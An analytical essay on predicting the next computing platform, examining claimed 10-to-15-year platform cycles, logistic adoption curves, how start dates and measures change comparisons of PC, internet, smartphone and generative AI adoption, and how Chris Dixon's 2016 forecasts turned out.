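# Predicting the next technology platform from past cycles

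## What the argument says and the terms it needs

Technology forecasters often predict the next computing platform from past ones. They list the past platforms, read regular timing or an order of succession into the list, and conclude that the next platform is due or that they already know which one it will be. A platform here is a technology on which others build products, as software firms did on the PC, shops and publishers on the web, and app developers on the smartphone.

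Benedict Evans, a technology analyst and former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, included such a list on a slide in the late 2025 edition of *AI eats the world* (Evans, 2025). The slide lists mainframes, PCs, web, smartphones and generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code on request, such as ChatGPT), without dates, alongside the line "Every 10-15 years, a platform shift reshapes technology". The spring 2026 edition (Evans, 2026) shows the same list twice.

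In *Mobile Computing* (2014), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein describe a computing platform as a base of compatible components that can be rearranged and on which firms and users build applications. Platforms compete for developers because developers' applications make a platform worth having. Gawer and Cusumano, in *Industry Platforms and Ecosystem Innovation*, add a distinction that forecasters tend to skip, between an internal platform, which is a common set of parts from which a company develops its own range of products, and an industry platform, which is a foundation on which outside firms develop theirs. The PC and the web are platforms in the second sense. A gadget can therefore sell in the millions without being a platform if hardly anyone except its maker builds anything for it.

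### Two forecasts from one list

People use the list of past platforms to forecast when the next one will come and what it will be. They usually treat these as one forecast, but the two rest on different premises, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

The forecast of when is the periodicity argument. It speaks of platform transitions, meaning the periods in which new products and investment move from one platform to another:

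1. Past platform transitions came at roughly regular intervals, say every 10 to 15 years.
2. Whatever spaced them out in the past is still at work.
3. The latest transition began in a known year.
4. So the next transition is due 10 to 15 years after that year.

The forecast of what is the succession argument:

1. Each past platform gave way to a later one.
2. The present platform will give way too.
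3. One candidate, X, looks the way earlier successors looked at the same stage.
4. So X will be the next platform.

Predicting when the next platform will arrive is separate from predicting what it will be. Someone can accept the periodicity argument with no idea what is coming, or be certain about headsets or voice assistants but vague about the decade.

The periodicity argument is weakest in its claim that the next platform is "due". Even a series of events with no rhythm has an average gap. Suppose new platforms arrive by a constant-rate process, with a one-in-twelve chance that a transition begins in any given year, however long ago the last one came. The average gap would be twelve years, and a forecaster looking back would find an "every twelve years or so" pattern. Yet the next transition would be no likelier in the twelfth year after the last one than in the second. The argument therefore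 needs gaps that cluster around the average more tightly than chance would produce, and there are very few gaps to test this with. The five names on the list give four gaps, and the fourth ends at generative AI. Anyone who uses the list to argue that generative AI arrived on schedule has only the three earlier gaps as evidence.

The term "gave way" in the succession argument is ambiguous. Evans describes a platform shift as the moment when all innovation, investment and company creation "switches over" to the new platform. This describes where new effort goes, and the old platform may keep most of its users for decades. One of Evans's charts shows Microsoft's share of all computers sold collapsing after smartphones arrived. But the chart counts smartphones as computers, so the share would have fallen steeply even if Microsoft's sales had never dropped. Whether PCs "gave way" therefore depends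 on whether one looks at Microsoft's share or its sales.

It is also hard to spot a successor by looking for a substitute for the current platform. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, studied thirty years of the industry and found that young platforms first served newly founded segments of the market and only later competed with established platforms. The paper calls this indirect entry. If that is the usual route, a candidate's resemblance to earlier successors will be faint at the stage when a forecast would be useful.

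None of this affects the weaker claim that some new platform will come eventually and that today's leading firms may not lead it. The list supports that claim reasonably well. The disputed forecasts are those that give a date or a name.

### The diffusion curve

Behind both arguments stands a picture of how a technology spreads. A diffusion curve is a graph of the share of people, workers or firms using a technology over time. For technologies that succeed it tends to look like a stretched S, and the usual formula for that shape is the logistic curve:

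y = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here y is the share of users at time t, and the analyst has to estimate the other three values. K is the ceiling, the share at which the curve levels off. It can be below 100%, since some people never want the technology. The growth rate r sets how steep the S is, and the share takes about 4.4/r to climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. The midpoint, t0, is when the technology reaches half its ceiling and spreads fastest.

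A made-up technology with a ceiling of 80% of adults, a growth rate of 0.4 a year and a midpoint in year 10 would reach 1.4% of adults in year 0, about 9.5% in year 5, 40% in year 10, about 70% in year 15 and nearly 79% in year 20. The climb from 8% to 72%, a tenth to nine tenths of the ceiling, would take eleven years. Growth is close to exponential far below the ceiling and slows later because fewer people are left to adopt the technology.

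Early data provide almost no information about the formula's ceiling. For example, a second technology could have the same growth rate as the one above, but a ceiling of only 40% and a midpoint about a year and eight months earlier. Over the first three years, the two would never differ by more than about a quarter of a percentage point, which no survey could detect. By year 20, the first would have twice as many users as the second. A forecaster who has only early data must therefore get the ceiling from another source, and most use an earlier platform's. That assumes the candidate will do as well as the earlier platform, which is what the forecaster needed to show.

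The analyst also has to choose a start date, the year from which adoption is counted. There are always several reasonable choices: the invention, the first product on sale, or the first product that ordinary people bought. The start date is not the same as t0, which comes later and which the analyst estimates from the data. Moving a start date can reverse a comparison such as "this technology reached 40% in ten years and that one took fifteen." It does not affect a comparison of growth rates, because r stays the same whichever year we call year zero.

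Start dates matter even more in the periodicity argument, since the gaps are differences between them. *Computing Technology Waves of Development* (2024), by the design consultancy Dubberly Design Office, dates personal computers to 1981, the internet to 1993, cloud computing to 2006, smartphones to 2007 and wearable computers to 2014. The gaps are 12, 13, 1 and 7 years. Leaving out cloud computing and wearables, as Evans's row does, makes them 12 and 14, as in the slogan. Moving the PC's start back to 1975, where Evans begins a chart of PC sales by maker, turns the 12 into 18. Each of these choices is defensible, but whether the gaps look regular depends on them.

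### What "adoption" measures

The vertical axis needs as much care as the horizontal one, because people may be counting any of four things when they say how many have adopted a technology.

- Units shipped. This counts sales, so it includes replacements, second devices and devices that end up in a drawer. Shipments can rise for years while the number of users stands still.
- People who have ever tried it. This number can hardly fall, because nobody can un-try a product. It gives no sign of people giving up.
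- Regular users. This comes closest to the everyday meaning, but it depends on how often counts as regular. Daily, weekly and monthly use give three different curves for the same product.
- Hours spent or tasks done. This measures how much people rely on the technology. It is the hardest to collect and often the most relevant, particularly for claims about work or productivity.

Adoption rates also depend on whether they count firms or workers. If a firm counts as a user once one employee uses the technology, the share of firms using it will be much higher than the share of workers.

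ChatGPT shows how much measures of adoption can differ. In the May 2026 edition, Evans reported more than 900 million weekly users, of whom only 5%, or about 45 million, were paying. He also calculated from OpenAI's year-end summaries for users that at least 80% of them had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. These figures describe the same product within a few months, and a speaker could use them to present it as a universal habit or an occasional convenience. Six months earlier, Evans had asked why OpenAI announces weekly users and not daily ones. By then he had also collected ten surveys of chatbot use in the United States. He called the data "early, scattered and inconsistent", though most of it pointed to many more occasional users than daily ones.

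Investment is another measure, and it is the one built into the idea of a platform transition. By Evans's count, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned about $700 billion of capital spending for 2026. The move to generative AI was far along in spring 2026 if judged by where the money was going, but at an early stage if judged by paying users. Two people using different measures could therefore date the same transition years apart and both be right.

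This is why nobody can check a forecast that does not name its measure. One example is "AI agents will be as common as smartphones by 2030", where an AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. In 2030, a defender could cite the share of people who have ever used an agent, a critic could cite the hours of work done with agents, and neither would have to concede. A testable version would be "By December 2030, at least half of employed adults in the United States will hand a task to an AI agent at least once a week, according to a named survey." It has a measure, a population, a threshold and a date. Many platform forecasts lack at least two of these.

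### Reference classes, and the candidates that are missing

Both arguments are inferences from past cases to a new one. There is a respectable method for making such inferences, and an example of it done properly helps show how it works.

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes how he and a team set out in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year, he asked everyone to estimate privately when they would deliver a draft. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight more years to finish.

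The similar teams are the reference class, the set of past cases one compares with a new case. The 40% is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class. Kahneman calls a forecast made from the class alone a baseline prediction, which the forecaster then adjusts for whatever is special about the new case. He writes that the near-perfect hit was a fluke and that the method only gives "an indication of where the ballpark is", provided the class is well chosen.

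The expert could give the 40% failure rate only because he remembered the teams that failed. If he had looked only at finished textbooks, he would still have found that such projects take seven to ten years, but he would have put the failure rate at zero. A list of past platforms has the same problem because it includes only platforms that succeeded. Statisticians call this error selection on success, which means drawing conclusions about what leads to success from cases chosen because they succeeded.

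Leaving out failed candidates weakens the succession argument most. If twenty technologies had at some time been serious candidates for the next platform and four had succeeded, the base rate would be 20%. If there had only ever been four candidates and all had succeeded, it would be 100%. The row on the slide would look the same in both cases.

Studying what the winners had in common does not help either. Suppose all four drew huge investment early on and sceptics dismissed them all as toys. If twelve of the sixteen losers also had both features, a candidate with both has a 4 in 16 chance of winning, or 25%, against 20% for a candidate we know nothing about. The shared features raise the chance by five percentage points, and we can calculate that only by counting the losers too.

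Evans does note that people forget how many ideas failed with each new platform. His examples are Pointcast and portals from the early web, and WAP and i-mode from the early mobile internet. These products and standards lost out within platforms that won. The base rate depends on a separate group, the technologies that people proposed as platforms but that never became platforms.

Before counting past cases, someone has to decide which ones belong in the class. One could compare a new headset with all computing devices, with games consoles, or with everything a large company ever announced as the successor to the smartphone, and each class would give a different base rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. As Alan Hájek puts it in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, it arises when one wants the probability of something that can be classified in various ways.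 *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can shrink the problem for someone who makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case, such as the next computing platform.

A forecaster can set the rule for which technologies to include before looking at the outcomes, and base it only on facts that people had at the time. One such rule is "every technology that a major vendor publicly called the next platform between 2010 and 2020." The rule "technologies that changed computing" depends on the outcomes, so it includes only the technologies that succeeded.

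## How PCs, the web and smartphones spread

Most claims about how fast a new technology is spreading compare it with the PC, the internet or the smartphone, because these have long survey records. The records are mostly American and begin late. Nobody funds a national survey about a product until many people use it, so the records largely omit the slow first years of adoption, which forecasters would most like to see.

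### The three curves

The main source on the spread of the PC is the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey the US government uses to calculate the unemployment rate. In October 1984 the Census Bureau added questions about computers to it, and 25% of workers said they used one for their job. The bureau asked again in 1989, 1993, 1997, 2001 and 2003. The share of workers was about 37% in 1989, 47% in 1993 and 56% in 2003. Use outside work started far lower, at about 5% of working-age adults in 1984. The share of adults aged 18 to 64 who used a computer either at work or outside it rose from 20% in 1984 to 70% in 2003.

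But the question was about "a computer" rather than a PC, so a bank clerk using a mainframe terminal in 1984 could truthfully answer yes. The 25% therefore includes users of both the old and new platforms, and the share of workers using PCs was lower by an unknown amount. Writers who cite the figure as PC adoption usually don't mention this.

The longest series on internet use comes from the United Nations' International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which bases its estimates on counts from national regulators and service providers. By its figures, about 20% of Americans were online in 1997, 36% in 1999 and 60% in 2002. Reaching 90% took roughly two more decades. The Census Bureau first asked about internet use in the CPS in 2001, and its results up to 2009 are close to the ITU's. The Pew Research Center's estimate for 2000 was 52%, compared with the ITU's 43%, partly because Pew surveys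 only adults while the ITU includes children in the population. All of these series count people who only sent e-mail as internet users, so none measures use of the web specifically.

Pew began asking American adults about smartphones in 2011, and 35% owned one that May. The share rose to 77% in November 2016, 85% in early 2021 and 90% in 2023. People who own a smartphone generally use it every day, so ownership is a fair measure of use here.

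### How the start date changes the ranking

The surveys recorded nearly the same level of adoption for all three technologies: 37% of workers for the computer in 1989, 36% of the population for the internet in 1999 and 35% of adults for the smartphone in 2011. We can therefore compare how long each took to reach that level, counting from each start date an analyst might choose.

| Technology and level | Early start date | Middle start date | Late start date |
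|---|---|---|---|
| Computer at work, 37% in 1989 | Altair 8800 (1975): 14 years | Apple II (1977): 12 years | IBM PC (1981): 8 years |
| Internet, 36% in 1999 | Internet protocols (1983): 16 years | Mosaic browser (1993): 6 years | Commercial traffic (1995): 4 years |
| Smartphone, 35% in 2011 | IBM Simon (1994): 17 years | BlackBerry phone (2002): 9 years | iPhone (2007): 4 years |

Counting from the late start dates, the internet and the smartphone each took four years and the PC took eight. Counting from the early dates, the PC was the fastest of the three and the smartphone the slowest. The claim that smartphones spread twice as fast as PCs therefore depends on counting from 2007 for smartphones and 1981 for PCs, and writers who make it may not realize they have chosen those dates.

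A sensible rule is to measure each platform's spread from the first product that a mass market could buy. That excludes the Altair, a kit for hobbyists; the internet protocols of 1983, which linked research computers that almost nobody outside universities and the military could reach; and the Simon, a touchscreen phone that IBM sold briefly and in small numbers. The starting dates for PCs and smartphones are still open to argument, because the Apple II, the Commodore PET and Tandy's TRS-80 all went on sale in 1977 to people who were not electronics hobbyists, and BlackBerry had millions of customers before the iPhone existed.

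A rule of this kind is also biased because it counts only from the point when somebody has made the technology cheap and usable, and leaves out the years of preparation before that. The rule is fine for a candidate already on sale in a mature form, but it is misleading for one still at the Altair stage, because the four years of the iPhone's climb cannot be used to estimate the thirteen years between the Simon and the iPhone.

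### Old platforms kept their users

The curves above overlap. Computer use was still rising when the internet took off, and internet use was still rising when the iPhone came out. Evans, in *Disrupting mobile* (2016), explains this by the same indirect entry that Bresnahan and Greenstein found. PCs sold first to a new and much larger group of customers, and the resulting economies of scale let them replace most of the older machines a decade or two later. The replacement was partial, and IBM's installed base of mainframe computing was still growing through the 2000s, decades after the Apple II shipped in 1977.

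Windows also sold well after its influence declined. Evans dates the end of Microsoft's control over the industry's direction to 1995, the year of Windows 95, because developers' attention then moved to the internet. Yet Microsoft sold far more copies of Windows after 1995 than before, because most people used a Windows PC to get online.

PC shipments also held up after the smartphone arrived. The market research firm IDC counted about 350 million PCs shipped in 2011 and about 349 million in 2021, fourteen years after the iPhone, when the pandemic had sent people home to work. Shipments were about 263 million in 2024, a real decline from the peak, but smartphones have not replaced PCs. In 2016 Evans expected annual PC sales of 200 to 250 million within a few years, which was a little low, and sales of mobile-type devices around ten times as high. Smartphones outsold PCs by a little under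 five to one in 2024, but the comparison is rough because Evans also counted tablets and other devices with mobile chips.

So the mainframe and the PC gave way only in the sense that investment and new products moved elsewhere. If new platforms grow by finding new customers, the smartphone's successor faces a problem, which Evans raised himself. Mobile reaches practically everyone, so there is no larger group left to sell to. One answer he considered was that a new layer could run on the old devices and draw attention away from them, as the web did. He suggested that AI might be such a layer.

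### Generative AI against the PC and the internet

The most careful attempt to compare the adoption of generative AI with that of earlier platforms is *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024). It uses the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of American adults aged 18 to 64 that the three economists had run since 2020. They copied the questions and their order from the government's Current Population Survey (CPS) so that they could check their results against it. In 2024 they added questions on generative AI, modelled on the Census Bureau's old computer questions. They changed "Do you use a computer for your job?" to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The bureau had also asked about computer use "at home", but the economists asked about AI use "outside your job" because people carry it around on their phones.

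The respondents in *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) came from a panel of about 15 million people that the survey company Qualtrics maintains. Members sign up, so the panel is not a random sample. Each valid response cost $5.50, of which the participant received between $1.65 and $2.75. Qualtrics sent invitations to match the population by age, sex, education, income and region, and excluded anyone who finished in under half the typical time or would not promise thoughtful answers. After a pilot in June 2024, the survey drew 5,014 responses in August and 5,329 in November. The economists weighted the answers to match the CPS on education, employment, marital status and occupation. The module opened with a definition of generative AI and three examples, ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney. The 25.5% of respondents who had never heard of generative AI skipped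 the rest of the module.

Pooling data from August and November, Bick and colleagues found that 39.6% of adults used generative AI. Among workers, 26.5% used it for their job, and 33.7% of all adults used it outside work. To compare it with earlier technologies, they measured time from the first mass-market product, using the IBM PC in 1981, the opening of the internet to commercial traffic in 1995 and ChatGPT in 2022. After two years, about 39% of adults used generative AI, compared with 20% for the internet. Computer use was 20% after three years, the earliest point for which figures exist. The gap was smaller at work, where 27% used generative AI after two years and 25% used computers after three. Outside work, the figures were 34% and 5%.

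In a footnote, the paper acknowledges that starting the PC in 1977 would make its adoption look slower, which would widen AI's lead. It also discloses that the choice of dates rested partly on ChatGPT's answers to questions about each technology's first mass-market product. This is an odd method, since ChatGPT is itself part of the comparison, but the dates are conventional.

The checks were reasonable but limited. In December 2024 the economists put the same module into another online survey with a different panel, and got 40.7% overall and 27.1% at work. This tested the panel but not the questions, which were the same. The economists also compared their figures with a Pew survey that recruited people by post, including people without internet access. Pew found in February 2024 that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT, and they found 29% in August and November. ChatGPT was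 growing in the months between, so the match is a little less reassuring.

### The revision of the 2024 figures

In the first published results for August 2024, from NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI*, 39.4% of adults used generative AI and 28% of workers used it for their job. The current figures for that month are 44.6% of adults and 33.3% of workers, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* in FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. A note on the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) attributes the difference to a change in the order of the survey questions.

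The change of order shifted the estimate by five percentage points, about as much as the revised series grew in the seven months after August 2024. It also changed a headline result. The working paper of February 2025 described adoption at work as having been as fast as the PC's, but *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, as published in *Management Science* in 2026, describes it as faster and puts the late-2024 share at 45% of adults. The Census Bureau's 1984 interview can't be redone in a different order, so only the AI figures in the comparison changed.

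Firm surveys have had the same problem. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*, the Census Bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI in "producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about "any of its business functions", and measured adoption immediately rose from about 10% of firms to 17%. A diffusion curve drawn through those points would show a sudden take-off that never happened. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports adoption of about 18% among firms at the end of 2025, and about 41% among workers in the economists' survey.

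The economists now run their survey every quarter. These are all the waves so far, with the August 2026 figures from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which they maintain:

| Wave | Adults 18–64 who use generative AI | Workers who use it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| February 2025 | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| May 2025 | 51.9% | 35.1% |
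| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| February 2026 | 57.9% | 43.4% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |
| August 2026 | 60.8% | 40.5% |

In the last row, overall use fell by one point, which is well within what chance would produce between two samples of 5,000. Use at work fell by 4.7 points. Each wave has about 3,500 workers, and chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 2.3 points between two random samples of that size. So either fewer Americans were using AI at work in August than in May, or something about the panel or the questionnaire changed. The season is a poor explanation, since there was no such drop in August 2025. The share of all working hours that people spend using AI also fell to 5.3%, from the 6.3% that *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported for May.

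Other surveys do not settle whether the fall was real. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a summary of several surveys, still gave May's 62% as the newest overall figure on 18 November 2026 and described the trend as a steady rise. For use at work, it reported that Gallup and the three economists had found continued increases towards 50%, while Hartley and colleagues had found a decrease. Gallup's later figure is higher, at 53% of employees in the third quarter of 2026 (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*), but it counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year, a much looser test than the economists' question. A real fall of nearly five points in three months seems less likely than a quirk of one survey wave, but the November results will be better evidence.

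Looser questions also raise the overall figure. In *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI*, written for a trade association of technology companies, Wham (2026) reports that 75% of American adults "have used" generative AI, up from 45% two years earlier. That figure includes everyone who has ever tried it.

### Comparing speeds without a start date

The Harvard University tracker also includes the claim that generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took. The 44% fits the spring of 2026 better than the August figure beside it. The "third" is correct on the economists' dates. Computers at work passed 44% in about 1992, eleven years after the IBM PC, and generative AI did so a little over three years after ChatGPT. Counting the PC from 1977 makes generative AI more than four times as fast. Counting generative AI from 2020, when OpenAI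 opened its text generator GPT-3 to outside developers, makes it slightly less than twice as fast. Generative AI spread faster at work than the PC on all of these dates, but how much faster depends on which dates are used.

The claim that it beat the internet is less certain. Comparing growth rates does not require a start date. The table uses the figures above and assumes a ceiling of 100% for all four technologies.

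| Technology | Rise | Period | Points a year | Growth rate r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer, work or home | 20% to 70% | 1984 to 2003 | 2.6 | 0.12 |
| Internet | 20% to 60% | 1997 to 2002 | 8.0 | 0.36 |
| Smartphone | 35% to 77% | 2011 to 2016 | 7.6 | 0.33 |
| Generative AI | 45% to 61% | 2024 to 2026 | 8.1 | 0.33 |

Adoption of the internet, the smartphone and generative AI rose by about eight percentage points a year, much faster than adoption of the PC. Because the pace has been flat since the PC, these figures don't support the common claim that each new technology spreads faster than the one before. The pattern doesn't depend on the assumed ceiling for adoption. With a ceiling of 95% for every technology, the growth rates become 0.12 for the PC, 0.37 for the internet, 0.36 for the smartphone and 0.35 for generative AI. However, the populations differ (all ages for the internet, all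 adults for the smartphone, and ages 18 to 64 for the PC and generative AI), and the generative AI figures cover only two years.

Generative AI is far ahead of where the internet was at the same age, and the lead seems to come from its first two years. When the economists first asked, 21 months after ChatGPT's release, the share using it was already around 45%, a level the internet took more than five years to reach after 1995. In the two years since, use of generative AI has grown at the internet's pace.

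### What people had to buy

The most likely reason for the head start is price, an explanation Bick and colleagues also raise. In the 1980s, households had to buy expensive hardware to get a computer, and in the 1990s they needed a modem and a subscription to get online. ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, Deming described home computers and internet access as "base layers" for generative AI, and called generative AI a complementary innovation to the internet.

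Their own results support this explanation. At home, where the family paid for the computer, early adoption was 34% for AI and 5% for the PC. At work, where the employer paid, it was 27% for AI and 25% for the PC. The later revision raised the AI figure at work to about 32%, but that gap is still much smaller than the one at home. Cost is probably not the full explanation, since a home computer in 1984 was also less useful than an office one.

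The same share of users can reflect very different levels of commitment. A household that reported having a computer in 1984 had paid a large sum for it, often more than a thousand dollars, while someone who reported using AI in 2024 may have only typed a few free questions into a phone. Bick and colleagues conclude that similar adoption at work need not imply similar benefits. One could also argue that PC owners in 1984 should be compared with people who pay for AI, who are a small minority of ChatGPT's users.

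That goes too far, I think, would be the reply of someone who cares about platforms, and the reply is a good one.

Developers choosing a platform want to know how many people an application could reach, and free users count towards that as much as paying ones. The web became a platform even though it was cheap to use for anyone who already had a PC. So the caveat weakens inferences from AI's fast start to its value, but not the inference that unusually many people were within reach unusually early.

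The economists also found that early users of generative AI closely resembled early PC users. In 1984, 20% of workers without a college degree used a computer at work, against about 42% of those with one. In 2024, 18% of workers without a degree used generative AI at work, compared with 36% of those with a bachelor's and 41% of those with a graduate degree. Both technologies were less common among workers over 50. The exception was sex, as women were more likely than men to use a computer at work in 1984 (30% against 22%), because so many women worked as secretaries, but less likely to use generative AI at work in 2024 (24% against 29%).

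This is weak evidence that AI is following the PC's path, though a defender of the succession argument could cite it. Deming told the Harvard Gazette that younger and better-educated people are the first to adopt almost every new technology. If so, the technologies that failed had the same kind of early adopters as those that succeeded.

### The ceiling

The adoption curves so far don't establish where generative AI will level off, and early data help little. For example, two logistic curves with a growth rate of r = 0.5 per year are nearly the same for the first two years, even if one has a ceiling of 100% and a midpoint at year 10 and the other has a ceiling of 20% and a midpoint at year 6.78.

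By year 4 there is a gap of three quarters of a point, which a good survey might pick up. But a forecaster does not know the growth rate either, and has to estimate it from the same few points. If r may vary too, the gap closes. A curve with a ceiling of 100%, a growth rate of 0.46 and a midpoint at year 10.9 follows the 20% curve almost exactly for the first four years:

| Year | Ceiling 100%, r = 0.5 | Ceiling 20%, r = 0.5 | Ceiling 100%, r = 0.46 |
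|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67% | 0.65% | 0.66% |
| 2 | 1.80% | 1.68% | 1.64% |
| 4 | 4.74% | 3.99% | 4.02% |
| 10 | 50% | 17% | 40% |
| 20 | 99% | 20% | 98% |

In year 2, the 20% curve and the slower curve differ by 0.04 percentage points. A pollster would need a random sample of roughly 400,000 people to tell them apart.

In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994), Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis measured how uncertain fitted ceilings are. They generated data from S-curves with known ceilings, added random error and fitted about 35,000 curves to the results. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve, and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the truth nine times out of ten. This is useful but slightly circular, since a forecaster must know the ceiling to know that the data cover half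 the curve. A 20% error is also wide. For an estimated ceiling of 75% of adults, it gives a range of 60% to 90%.

Generative AI adoption is far enough along that its ceiling should be starting to show, but the latest two survey waves support different ceilings. A logistic curve through the overall figures for August 2024 and May 2026 gives 54.5% for August 2025 if the ceiling is 100%, exactly what the survey found then, and 56.1% if the ceiling is 70%. If the curve ends at August 2026 instead, the 100% ceiling gives 52.8% for August 2025 and the 70% ceiling gives 54.1%, so the lower ceiling fits better. This reversal comes from a one-point dip between the two waves, which may be pure noise. Extended to August 2030, the curves that end at the latest wave reach 85% of working-age adults with the 100% ceiling and 69% with the 70% ceiling.

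AI adoption has no single ceiling across occupations. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports adoption of 87% among computer and information research scientists and 5% among animal caretakers. At least a fifth of workers use AI in more than 80% of occupations, but more than half use it in only 40% of occupations. The national adoption curve is the sum of hundreds of occupational curves, some nearly flat and some barely begun, so it need not be logistic.

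Company executives expect AI to spread little further. In a survey of senior managers in seven countries between May and July 2026, only a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI within three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's summary. But the economists found that workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that use can deepen after the number of users stops growing.

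The logistic formula also assumes a fixed ceiling, but for platforms the ceiling often changes. In 1984 families had little use for a home computer, and a forecaster who fitted a curve to household sales at the end of that decade would have estimated a modest ceiling. The web then gave people with no interest in computers a reason to buy one.

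## The claim that a new computing era comes every 10 to 15 years

Adoption figures show how fast a platform spreads once it has started, but not whether the next one is due. Chris Dixon, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, where Evans was working at the time, made the fullest argument on that question in *What's Next in Computing?* (2016). He gave three dates, an explanation and a list of candidates, and ten years later most of these can be checked.

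### Dixon's two phases and three dates

Dixon described two cycles that he thought ran mostly independently. The financial cycle gets the attention and swings unpredictably, while the product cycle drives the industry forward. He thought people could try to predict the product cycle by studying the past and extrapolating. In each product cycle, a new platform makes new applications possible, and the applications make the platform more valuable. The PC brought spreadsheets, the internet brought search engines and online shops, and the smartphone brought mobile messaging and ride hailing. Small product cycles start all the time, but major ones, which reshape the whole industry, had started about every 10 to 15 years.

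He divided each era into two phases. In the gestation phase the platform exists but is expensive, incomplete or hard to use. The growth phase starts when somebody releases a product that solves those problems, and use then grows exponentially. Dixon measured his 10 to 15 years between the starts of growth phases:

| Era | Gestation | Start of growth |
|---|---|---|
| PC | Altair (1975), Apple II (1977) | IBM PC, 1981 |
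| Internet | Text-based tool for academics and government, 1980s and early 1990s | Mosaic browser, 1993 |
| Smartphone | Sidekick and BlackBerry, early 2000s | iPhone and Android, 2007–8 |

Ten to fifteen years after 2007 is 2017 to 2022. Dixon wrote that if the pattern repeated, the next era should enter its growth phase within a few years, so its platform should already be in gestation. He looked for it among the promising but awkward devices of 2016.

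Dixon expected such devices to improve quickly for two reasons. First, phone makers had spent so much on processors and sensors that the parts were now available to everyone else, and the price of a basic computing system had dropped from about $100 to about $10. Second, AI was improving through deep learning, the method behind most of today's AI, in which a program learns from large amounts of data. In ImageNet, a photo-labeling contest for programs, the winners' error rates were 20 to 30% before deep learning, and by 2015 the best program made fewer errors than people. He thought AI might be entering a golden age.

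Putting the two together, Dixon named six candidates: self-driving cars, drones, the internet of things (everyday objects with a chip and a network connection), wearable computers, virtual reality and augmented reality. He did not list AI, which he expected to make the listed devices smart. Two months later, in StrictlyVC's *Chris Dixon on Competing with Internet Giants for AI and VR Talent* (2016), he gave the same six and left out bitcoin, which had long interested him but was, he said, a "long-term project". He also said that his interests as an investor were drones, virtual reality and AI, so he had money or reputation at stake in part of the list.

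Dixon closed with a caveat that people who repeat the claim tend to omit. He said that mobile might be the final era, that the next era might not arrive for a while, or that only some of his candidates might matter. He guessed that several new eras were about to begin at once. That is an odd conclusion to draw from a pattern of one era every 10 to 15 years, and it suggests that the devices persuaded him more than the dates did.

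The essay's weak spot is that its feedback loop explains why a platform grows quickly once it works, but not why the next one should start twelve years later rather than three or thirty. The adoption record does not fit one possible reason, that a platform takes about that long to fill its market and investors then look elsewhere. When Mosaic came out in 1993, 47% of American workers used a computer at work, and the figure was still rising.

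### How his forecasts turned out

| What Dixon wrote in February 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 80% of the world's people will have a smartphone by 2020 | Too high: between a half and three fifths did |
| Full autonomy for cars is probably no more than five years away | Too early, apart from one small service area |
| Augmented reality is probably coming sooner than people think | Too early: there is still no mass market for the glasses |
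| Wearables will support rich applications as smartphones do | Not so far: they sell as accessories to phones |
| Simple computer chips will soon cost less than a dollar | Right |
| AI may finally be entering a golden age | Right |
| Bots that can carry on full conversations are "a while" off | ChatGPT came out less than seven years later |

Dixon forecast that 80% of the "global population" would own smartphones, which was too high, though it would have been almost exactly right for adults. In *What comes after smartphones?*, an essay of December 2020, Evans put the number of owners at well over 4 billion and the number of adults at 5.7 billion. The world had about 7.8 billion people, so reaching 80% would have required every adult and half a billion children to own a smartphone. If "well over 4 billion" meant 4.5 billion, the number of owners was equal to 58% of all people and 79% of adults.

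The five years Dixon allowed for full autonomy ended in February 2021. Waymo, Google's sister company, had opened a driverless taxi service to the public in some Phoenix suburbs in October 2020, and on a generous reading that fulfilled his prediction. But he was describing a new computing platform, and a service covering about 50 square miles hardly qualifies. In his November 2025 slides, Evans judged that self-driving cars, after ten years and a vast amount of money, "might be starting to work". The technology did eventually arrive, but it took at least twice as long as Dixon predicted.

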